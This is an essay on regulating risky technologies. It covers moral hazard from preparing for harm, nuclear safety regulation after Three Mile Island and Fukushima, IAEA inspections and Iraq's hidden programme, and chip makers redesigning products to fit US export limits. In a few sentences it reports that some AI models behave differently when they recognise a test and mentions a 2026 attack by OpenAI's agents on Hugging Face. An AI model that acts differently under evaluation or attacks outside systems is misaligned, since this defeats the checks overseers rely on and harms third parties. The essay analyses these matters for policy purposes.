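Baselines based on old data reward firms that were dirty at the time and penalise those that had already cleaned up, and a new industry may have no useful history. Munnings and colleagues suggest a standard baseline for a whole industry instead, so that no plant can improve its own terms much. An old baseline would not help with a carbon reserve, because the problem there is how the market responds to the trigger.

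CFCs were easier to regulate than fossil fuels, which weakens the comparison. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and substitutes arrived within a few years, so the Montreal Protocol might have succeeded even with a worse design. A climate treaty with the same design might still fail, because fossil fuels are much harder to replace.

The Kigali Amendment offers a better test because it treats similar countries differently. It limits HFCs, a group of refrigerants. The baseline years are 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries and 2024 to 2026 for a second group, which includes India and several Gulf states. The second period ends this month. If each group's HFC use jumped in its own baseline years but not in the other group's, after allowing for growth and the pandemic, that would be strong evidence of inflated baselines. Researchers could check the reported figures against measurements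 of HFCs in the air where monitoring stations are close enough.

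## Does preparing for harm weaken the effort to prevent it?

The owners of the HFC-23 plants changed their behaviour because of a payment, and people may also change theirs because something protects them. A driver wearing a seat belt may drive faster, and a bank that expects a rescue may lend to riskier customers. If preparing for harm makes AI developers or their regulators less careful, preparation and prevention partly undo each other.

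### Why one can replace the other

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. "Self-protection", which is roughly prevention, lowers the probability of a loss, and "self-insurance", which is roughly coping, lowers its size. As in the gas-leak example, each is worth less once the other is in place, so someone who can cope well has less reason to spend on prevention. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) concludes that the two are substitutes for any given amount of ordinary insurance.

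Spending less on prevention because you're prepared for harm can be reasonable. If a town can treat everyone hurt by a gas leak, a leak does less harm, and it may be right to spend less on valves. Moral hazard becomes wasteful when whoever decides how much to spend on prevention doesn't bear the loss that remains.

Suppose a warehouse has a 10 per cent chance of a fire that would cause 1,000 in damage. Better wiring costs 30 and halves the chance, which saves 50 on average, so an uninsured owner may well install it. If she is fully insured at a fixed premium, she gains nothing from the wiring. If the insurer inspects the warehouse and takes 50 off the premium for good wiring, she again has a reason to install it. Ehrlich and Becker identified both effects, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains.

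Insurance can even increase prevention. An uninsured owner with few savings may be afraid of paying for the wiring and then losing the warehouse anyway, whereas an insured owner who pays for it is certain to get a lower premium.

Prevention and coping can also support each other when the same work serves both. A hospital that lists all its computers in order to patch them can use the same list to plan its backups. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) models both this effect and the opposite case, in which prevention and coping compete for the same staff and budget.

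The choice also depends on how an organisation measures risk. Value-at-Risk, a common measure in finance, ignores losses whose probability is below a set threshold, such as 1 per cent. In Chong's model, a manager judged by this measure never needs to combine prevention and coping, because once she pushes the probability of a loss just below the threshold, its size no longer counts. A measure that averages the losses in the worst 1 per cent of cases can justify doing both. But the more extreme the cases it covers, the more the two tend to be substitutes, even when they share costs.

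### The public

The best-known claim that safety measures make people careless comes from Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman used the trend from before the rules to predict later deaths, and found that actual deaths were no lower than predicted. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful. But if something else made the roads more dangerous and his forecast left it out, its effect would look like an effect of the rules.

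Cohen and Einav (2003) could make a better comparison because American states made seat belts compulsory at different times. Their data on belt use in every state showed that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously. Peltzman's conclusion that drivers cancel out the whole benefit of safety devices does not seem to hold for seat belts, though drivers may compensate for some devices.

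Flood defences may have a larger effect. A levee makes floods less frequent, and people then build on land they would otherwise have avoided. Here prevention weakens coping, since keeping houses off the flood plain would have limited the damage. Suppose a levee reduces floods from one every 20 years to one every 200, and the number of houses behind it grows from 100 to 500. The average loss falls from 5 houses a year to 2.5, but a single flood now destroys 500 houses instead of 100.

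Nicholas Pinter reported in 2005 that the St Louis area had gained about $2.2 billion of new development on land that was under water in the 1993 flood. It is unclear from this figure how much would have been built without levees, because cities near rivers often grow anyway and governments tend to put levees where they expect growth.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, without removing the carbon dioxide that warms it. Many environmentalists fear that people who hear about it will stop trying to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this on more than 650 people. They told some participants about a plan to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave everyone a chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the plan bought more offsets, apparently because they saw it as a threat.

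*Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) calls this an "inverse moral hazard". It gives three reasons why learning about geoengineering might increase support for cutting emissions: people may think geoengineering won't work, find it crazy or immoral, or take it as a sign of how serious climate change has become. All three are plausible when the idea is new, but they would probably weaken if geoengineering worked for 20 years and people got used to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of announcing such a technology than about the effects of relying on it.

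### Firms

The evidence on banks is much stronger. Deposit insurance repays customers if their bank fails, so they have less reason to avoid a reckless bank. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was larger where the insurance covered more and where legal and political institutions were weak.

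Deposit insurance also prevents harm, because customers who expect repayment don't rush to withdraw their money. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk in the years before the 2008 crisis but were safer during it. Over the whole period, the harm in normal times outweighed the benefit during the crisis, though good supervision reduced that harm.

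One weakness of comparing countries is that governments may introduce insurance because their banks are already fragile. Dam and Koetter (2012) avoided this problem by studying German banks from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics affected whether a troubled bank was likely to be rescued but had no direct effect on how risky the bank was, so the two researchers could isolate the effect of expecting a rescue. When that expectation rose by two standard deviations, a large change, a bank's probability of getting into serious trouble rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

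That is an increase of about 42 per cent, a little below the 47 per cent at which coping stopped being worthwhile in the gas-leak example. Rescues can therefore be worthwhile even if they make banks considerably more reckless. Regulators can also raise expectations of rescue by accident, as they may have done in 2023 when they protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank.

But a bank rescue gives money to the bank or its creditors, whereas a town's warning sirens don't pay a chemical company's debts. Coping with harm makes a firm less careful only if the firm would otherwise have borne some of the loss. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which already gives companies too little reason to prevent them.

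Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000, of which a developer expects to pay a tenth. A precaution that halves that chance is worth 50 to society but only 5 to the developer. If hospitals prepare well enough to halve the loss, the same precaution is worth 25 to society and 2.5 to the developer. Preparation reduces the developer's incentive by 2.5, but even without it the developer would ignore 45 of the 50 in benefits. The bank studies are strong evidence that firms take more risk when someone else will cover their losses, but much weaker evidence that firms do so when their victims are better protected.

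### Governments

A government that prepares for harm can unintentionally weaken its own prevention. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that can build dikes or store food for flood years. If it floods every other year, people must set aside a full year's reserve in each dry year. If higher dikes reduce flooding to once every 11 years, they need to set aside only a tenth as much. But suppose one agency stores the food, and another builds the dikes but gets no credit for this saving. If the stockpile makes flood years as comfortable as dry ones, the dike agency sees no benefit in having fewer floods and builds nothing. This result is theoretical, and Ihori and McGuire do not test it on real agencies.

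Voters may also push governments towards helping after a disaster. Using US county data, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Preparation spending included coping measures put in place beforehand, so the finding is evidence that politicians prefer to act late, but it doesn't show that preparing to cope with harm displaces preventing it.

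Protection has a further effect when governments depend on each other. Suppose two countries together emit 90 units of carbon dioxide. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2, and the E units that remain cause each country E²/2 in damage. Either country can spend 200 on sea walls that halve its own damage. Both see who has walls before deciding how much to cut, and they have no agreement on cuts.

| | Cuts by A | Cuts by B | Total cost to A | Total cost to B |
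|---|---|---|---|---|
| No walls | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Walls in A only | 18 | 36 | 686 | 1,296 |
| Walls in both | 22.5 | 22.5 | 959 | 959 |

Country A cuts less once it has walls. Country B knows this and cuts more to make up for part of the difference, which makes walls even more attractive to A. Each country is better off building walls whatever the other does, but if both build them, both end up worse off than if neither had. The loss comes from cutting less. If both built walls and kept cutting 30 units, each would pay only 875.

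Real governments may not calculate this way, and nobody can observe how much a country would have cut emissions without its sea walls. The Carnegie Endowment asserts that the promise of capturing carbon from power plants and factories delayed emission cuts, but it offers no comparison with what governments would otherwise have done. McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, complains that expert assessments tend to rate as unlikely the possibility that the promise of geoengineering would lead countries or large companies to cut emissions less. He wants assessments to count any such effect as one of the technology's risks, starting with decisions about large-scale research.

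Fear of moral hazard can also do damage. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game about preventing a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the other players decided how much to contribute to other measures. Those players kept contributing even when geoengineering was available. But the policymakers expected them to contribute less, so they tended not to use it, although everyone would have been better off if they had. The policymakers in the game were not real officials, but the result suggests that rejecting a coping measure merely because people might become complacent can be a mistake.

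There is little evidence that regulators and governments do less to prevent harm because they have prepared for it. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this, but the studies mostly measure something else.

### Charging for the risk

The most direct remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. To encourage prevention, the charge has to fall when they reduce the risk, as the warehouse owner's premium did. Suppose instead that a government spends $100 million on defences against AI-assisted attacks and divides the bill equally among ten developers. This is fairer than charging hospitals, but each developer pays $10 million however careful it is. A charge based on risk would require the regulator to make its own measurements, since a developer that reports its own risk has the same reason to understate it as a bank does.

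Another option is to make the firm bear the first part of any loss. A bank's shareholders can lose their money before the government helps anyone else, and an AI developer could be liable for harm up to a fixed amount. The amount has to be large enough to matter to the firm, and the firm has to be able to pay it.

Governments can also attach conditions to protection. In the United States, residents can buy federal flood insurance only if their community adopts rules for building on the flood plain. Similarly, the two countries with sea walls could agree to cut emissions before they build the walls.

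None of this requires giving less help to victims who have no influence over the risk. A patient in a hospital whose computers have failed cannot make an AI developer more careful, so giving her worse care would not help prevent such failures.

### What a test for AI would look like

There appears to be no direct evidence on whether preparing for harm from AI makes developers, users or regulators less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved a player ahead one and a half times as fast, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

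Players in the experiment did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when their maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and exploratory analysis suggested that falling behind had a similar effect. Competition may therefore matter more to developers than the size of their own possible losses, in which case cushioning those losses might have little effect on their choices. But the experiment varied only the players' own risk and included no outside victims or preparations for harm. It also had only 172 pairs across three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

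Researchers could adapt it by adding bystanders who lose money when unsafe development causes an accident. One group of pairs would play without a fund, a second with a fund that repays most of the bystanders' losses, and a third with the same fund financed by a charge on each unsafe choice. If unsafe choices rose with the free fund but not with the charge, that would be evidence that the fund creates moral hazard and that the charge counters it. Detecting a rise in unsafe choices from 50 to 60 per cent could take almost 400 pairs in each group if each pair supplied a single yes-or-no result, though repeated choices would reduce that number.

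There are too few real developers for a randomised trial, but a government could still look for evidence that announcing a large defence programme leads them to weaken their safeguards. If the programme covered cyberattacks but not biological weapons, outside testers could measure each company's safeguards against both before and after the announcement. If the safeguards against cyberattacks weakened relative to those against biological weapons at several companies, and nothing else had affected the two risks differently, the programme would be a likely cause. To study users, a government that cannot equip all its hospitals with backup systems at once could choose the order by lot, then check whether the hospitals equipped first became slower to install security updates.

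## Can regulators learn from accidents and evasion in time? The record in nuclear power and safeguards

Reactors melt down so rarely that nuclear regulators have to learn from one or two accidents. Inspectors who look for secret weapons programmes also have few cases to learn from, whereas hospitals suffer enough computer failures for researchers to compare one group with another. Both nuclear regulators and weapons inspectors have rewritten their rules after a failure surprised them, and in both fields the first big surprise did little enough damage to leave time for the changes.

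### What the rules had missed at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure stuck open. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument suggested that the reactor contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radiation.

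Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The rules had concentrated on a sudden break in the largest pipe, and engineers assumed that a plant able to survive this could survive any smaller leak. But a large break happens so fast that machines have to handle it, while a small leak can go on for hours and involve operators who may misunderstand it. In 1975, a government-funded team led by Norman Rasmussen had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large breaks did.

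In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn other owners, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. In *Three Mile Island*, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed eight investigations and found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had thought most of them unimportant.

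The NRC issued no full-power licences for more than a year. It then required instruments that showed the valve's actual position, more training on simulators, an engineering adviser on each shift and evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Emergency instructions had told operators what to do once they had identified the accident. The NRC changed them to start from symptoms such as a falling water level, so that operators could act before they knew the cause. To avoid missing another warning like Davis-Besse, it also began to study minor failures at all plants and to estimate how close each had come to damaging a core.

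In 1996, the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* found that some safety issues the NRC itself rated "high priority" had stayed open for nearly 20 years. But according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), plant owners felt that the stricter and more detailed standards distracted them from the most important safety problems. Congress took the owners' side in the 1990s, and in 2000 the NRC adopted a system that relies more on measured performance to judge plants.

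### Why the operators inspected one another

Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They visit each plant about every two years, grade it and report to the chief executive of the company that runs it. The public does not see the grades, but the heads of the other companies learn who is doing badly.

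Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the appalling safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them. The companies were hostages because an accident at one would harm the others. A second meltdown at a badly run plant might have led the public to demand that every plant close, so even careful operators had good reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

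The blogger Devanney gives a more financial explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident causes more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, while the clean-up at Three Mile Island eventually cost about $1 billion, so fear of closure was probably the stronger motive. Devanney also notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

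INPO could not always persuade a company by itself. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then complained to the company's board, and the company's leaders soon left. Self-regulation worked here because a public regulator had shown it would shut a plant down.

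American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this improvement came from INPO, from the NRC, or from the profit companies make by keeping reactors running. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the problems identified in evaluations of nuclear accidents.

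Davis-Besse embarrassed both inspectors a second time in 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost.

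### A limit on new demands

An owner who has spent billions on a reactor is vulnerable to a regulator that keeps adding requirements. The NRC's backfit rule, which took its present form in the 1980s, gives owners strong protection. Before the NRC imposes a new requirement on an existing plant, it must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It may ignore the cost if the plant doesn't meet an existing requirement, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the legal minimum. The owners' protection is incomplete because the NRC can redefine that minimum.

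An invented example shows how the test works. A filter costs $15 million and would avoid $10 billion of damage in a meltdown, at a plant with 20 years left to run:

expected benefit = years left × yearly chance of a meltdown × damage avoided

| Yearly chance of a meltdown | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million |
| 1 in 4,000 | $50 million |

The filter passes the backfit rule's test if the chance of a meltdown is above about 1 in 13,000. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of how often reactors melt down. If that estimate leaves out some kinds of accident, the rule will block improvements that would have been worth the money.

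### How much of the cost was regulation?

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation, and the order blames the commission for this. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that ever-tightening regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a nuclear plant.

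Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the rise. Regulation may still have contributed, because rules were tightening in those years too. Power companies had also cancelled dozens of orders before 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

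Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke costs down by component. "Soft" costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, caused over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Soft costs can also result from safety rules, since they include the work of an engineer who redraws a pipe to meet a new rule.

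The two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are harder to explain on Cohen's view. The NRC approved their design and granted a combined licence before the main construction began, which was meant to prevent expensive changes halfway through. The project still cost more than twice its original estimate of about $14 billion. Regulation probably raised costs a good deal, especially when rules changed during construction, but the claim that it quadrupled them is hard to defend.

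### Fukushima and equipment for the unforeseen

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the backup diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but the company asked for more study and built no extra protection. The plant's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

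A reactor's design basis is the set of events it must withstand by law. The flood at Fukushima exceeded the plant's design basis, and raising the seawall would have helped only against another flood. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power, whatever the cause. Under the industry's plan, FLEX, installed equipment such as batteries keeps the fuel cool at first. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant, and depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more within about 24 hours.

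This added a way to cope with accidents to the existing measures for preventing them. A portable pump is just as useful after a fire as after a flood, so nobody has to predict which will happen. The NRC declared the equipment necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was less willing to go further. In 2012 its staff proposed filters, at about $15 million each, for the containment vents of 31 reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The staff calculated that accidents were too unlikely for the filters' benefits to justify their cost, but argued that the figures were uncertain and that an extra layer of defence had value anyway. The commissioners postponed the decision and dropped the idea in 2015. Several European countries had required such filters after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

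In 2019 the NRC's commissioners also voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the portable equipment from the larger floods and earthquakes that plant operators had calculated since Fukushima. The agency had learned that some hazards were worse than its earlier estimates, and chose to deal with them plant by plant.

Japan, by contrast, required existing reactors to meet its new standards before restarting. Fewer than half of the 54 reactors it had in 2011 were running again by early 2026. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused more deaths, through cold, than the accident did. The backfit rule protects the public from such mistakes as well as protecting owners.

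### How often do reactors melt down?

The Rasmussen study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The Three Mile Island accident happened after American reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so. If the study had been right, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 2.5 per cent.

| Record | Years of reactor operation per meltdown |
|---|---|
| United States to 1979 | about 500 |
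| United States to 2025 | about 4,000 |
| World to 2025, counting Fukushima as three meltdowns | about 4,000 |
| World to 2025, counting Fukushima as one | about 6,700 |

The second row uses the total of almost 4,000 years of operation given in Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). The world rows count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima among roughly 20,000 years of operation. Including the 1966 partial fuel melt at Fermi 1, a small reactor near Detroit, would double the American rate.

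With one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, the true American rate could plausibly lie between 1 in 700 and 1 in 160,000 per reactor-year. The record also can't prove that the reforms after 1979 worked, because even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that the only accident fell in the first 500 reactor-years.

Smaller accidents give better evidence because there are more of them. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) studied nuclear incidents worldwide that cost more than $20 million. The rate of these incidents per reactor fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, moderate losses became less common, but the largest became more extreme relative to the rest. This is what we would expect if regulators had learned to prevent common failures but had learned much less about rare ones. At a meltdown rate of 1 in 4,000,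 the $15 million filter in the example would have been worth much more than it cost.

### The reform of 2025 and its results

In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. He demanded a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months of application and "stringent thresholds" for changing a design once construction has started. He also told the agency to reconsider the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small.

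In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said it would meet the executive order's 23 November deadline for revising its rules (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). One proposal would change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Another would make it harder for the NRC to order design changes during construction (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A third would no longer require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", though the dose limits themselves would stay (American Nuclear Society 2026, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp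 introduced by NRC*).

Licensing has become faster. In its account of the first year, the NRC (2026) lists a construction permit for an advanced reactor, approval to restart the closed Palisades plant, and a licence renewal finished in under 12 months. These results can't all be attributed to the order, because Congress had told the agency in 2024 to speed up and some of these applications were already under review.

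Other changes could make it harder for the NRC to notice its mistakes. In November it published a rule that narrows the work of its independent committee of safety experts. The committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and would lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's nuclear orders have compromised the agency's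 independence. Nieh denies this, and told Murphy the agency would not approve anything unsafe to meet a deadline.

Officials can measure faster approvals within months, but a change in the risk of a meltdown could stay hidden for decades. Suppose each of about 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and the reform doubles it. The chance of ten years without a meltdown would fall only from 91 per cent to 83 per cent, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the reform was safe. The NRC would have to monitor minor failures instead, which takes experienced staff.

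### A secret programme beside the inspected one

A reactor doesn't try to deceive its inspectors, but a government might. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the others keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the agreements of the 1970s, each government declared its material and inspectors audited it:

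missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Because of measurement errors, the result is rarely zero. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be out by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. So inspectors also use cameras and seals. But even perfect accounts would cover only what the government had declared.

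Iraq took advantage of this. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was there, and found no violation. In other buildings at the same centre, which the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Iraq also built undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, where it installed electromagnetic enrichment machines, a technology most experts considered obsolete.

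After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With help from defectors and intelligence agencies, they uncovered a programme that had employed thousands of people. They also learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to make a bomb quickly by extracting uranium, between inspections, from fuel the IAEA was checking. The inspectors had known exactly where that fuel was, but this might not have been enough to stop the plan.

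### Looking for what nobody declared

The IAEA first made better use of the powers it already had. In 1992 its analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Early detection gave other governments more than a decade to stop the programme, but they failed to do so.

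Other reforms needed new legal powers, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. A government that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which are very hard to remove completely.

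The IAEA now compares a country's declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, and sends inspectors where it finds discrepancies. Suppose a secret workshop is in one of 200 buildings and inspectors can visit ten a year. If they choose ten at random from the full list each year, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding it within ten years. If other evidence narrows the list to 40 buildings, the chance rises to 94 per cent. This assumes that the government neither moves the workshop nor cleans it successfully after receiving notice.

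Inspectors have often got their leads from outsiders. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The following year, inspectors' samples showed highly enriched particles at another Iranian site, even though Iran had renovated the building. Inspectors were good at testing a suspicion once somebody else had raised it.

The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt have long declined. Brazil points to its joint inspection system with Argentina, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. Iran applied the protocol for two periods and stopped each time during a dispute. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The governments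 that most need watching can therefore still limit what inspectors see, although refusing gives others a reason to suspect them.

### When a failure leaves time to learn

The American nuclear industry was small enough in 1979 for its chief executives to meet in one room and press a badly run company to improve. This would not be possible with thousands of laboratories, or with everyone who downloads an AI model. A regulator of another technology can check whether its industry is small enough before any accident happens, by counting the organisations able to cause one. If that number doubles every year, an arrangement like INPO would soon stop working.

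Radiation makes a serious accident difficult to hide. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. In a field without such a signal, a regulator can estimate how many incidents it is missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose firms report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers independently find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The researchers found half of the reported incidents, so if they found half of all incidents, the total is about 60. An overlap of only three would imply about 400. The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because both lists tend to contain the incidents that are easiest to notice.

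Lawmakers can impose liability more easily than they can create fear of a shared disaster, but the liability has to be large enough to change what firms do. After Three Mile Island, investors marked down the shares of other companies that owned reactors. AI developers or gene-editing firms would have a similar reason to inspect one another if an accident at one firm raised its competitors' insurance premiums, but not if it merely sent them more customers.

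Three Mile Island was survivable partly because regulators had required a containment building before anyone knew which accident it would have to contain. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 was also survivable, though one case is little evidence of what a more capable system would do. Researchers could test whether smaller failures usually precede the worst ones in a field by looking for earlier incidents with the same cause, as investigators of Three Mile Island could do with Davis-Besse. They would also need to know how many small failures were not followed by worse ones, or every incident would look like a warning in hindsight. If the worst failures usually have such forerunners, a regulator that studies near misses has a chance to act in time. Otherwise it has to rely on precautions taken before the first serious failure and on the option value of waiting.

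## How AI developers, chip makers and AI systems have responded to rules and tests

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI has no equivalent material. The closest thing governments have found is computing power. They can control who buys advanced chips or place extra duties on models that took a great deal of computation to train. They also rely on tests of what a finished model can do. Companies have responded to all of these measures, and some AI models now behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

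### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains that a chip had to reach two limits at once to fall under the rule. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power:

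processing power = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, and it transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The next month Nvidia began selling the A800, which Data Center Dynamics reports is essentially the same chip with that rate cut to 400. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Nvidia later modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

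A slower connection matters because thousands of chips have to share results constantly while they train a large model. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips keep calculating while data is in transit. SemiAnalysis judged the new chips nearly identical to the old ones in practice and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS came to think the new chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

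On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and now restricted chips based on their processing power and performance density (processing power divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). According to Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a chip was restricted if its processing power score was at least 4,800, or if it scored between 2,400 and 4,800 and had a density of at least 1.6. Rhodium Group, in *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), took the revision as a signal to chip designers that special versions for China were not worth making, because "the rules will catch up".

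Nvidia designed three new chips that sat just inside the revised limits, and SemiAnalysis published their details within about a month of the revision. The best known, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 under the rules. That is less than a sixth of the H100's score, so the revision made the chip much worse for training. But BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering questions, and this use took up a larger share of AI computing over the next two years. The United States began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025.

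| US rule | What BIS measured | Nvidia's response | Time before BIS restricted the new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing power and data exchange | A800, on sale within about a month | 12 months |
| October 2023 | Processing power and density | H20, designed within about a month | 18 months |

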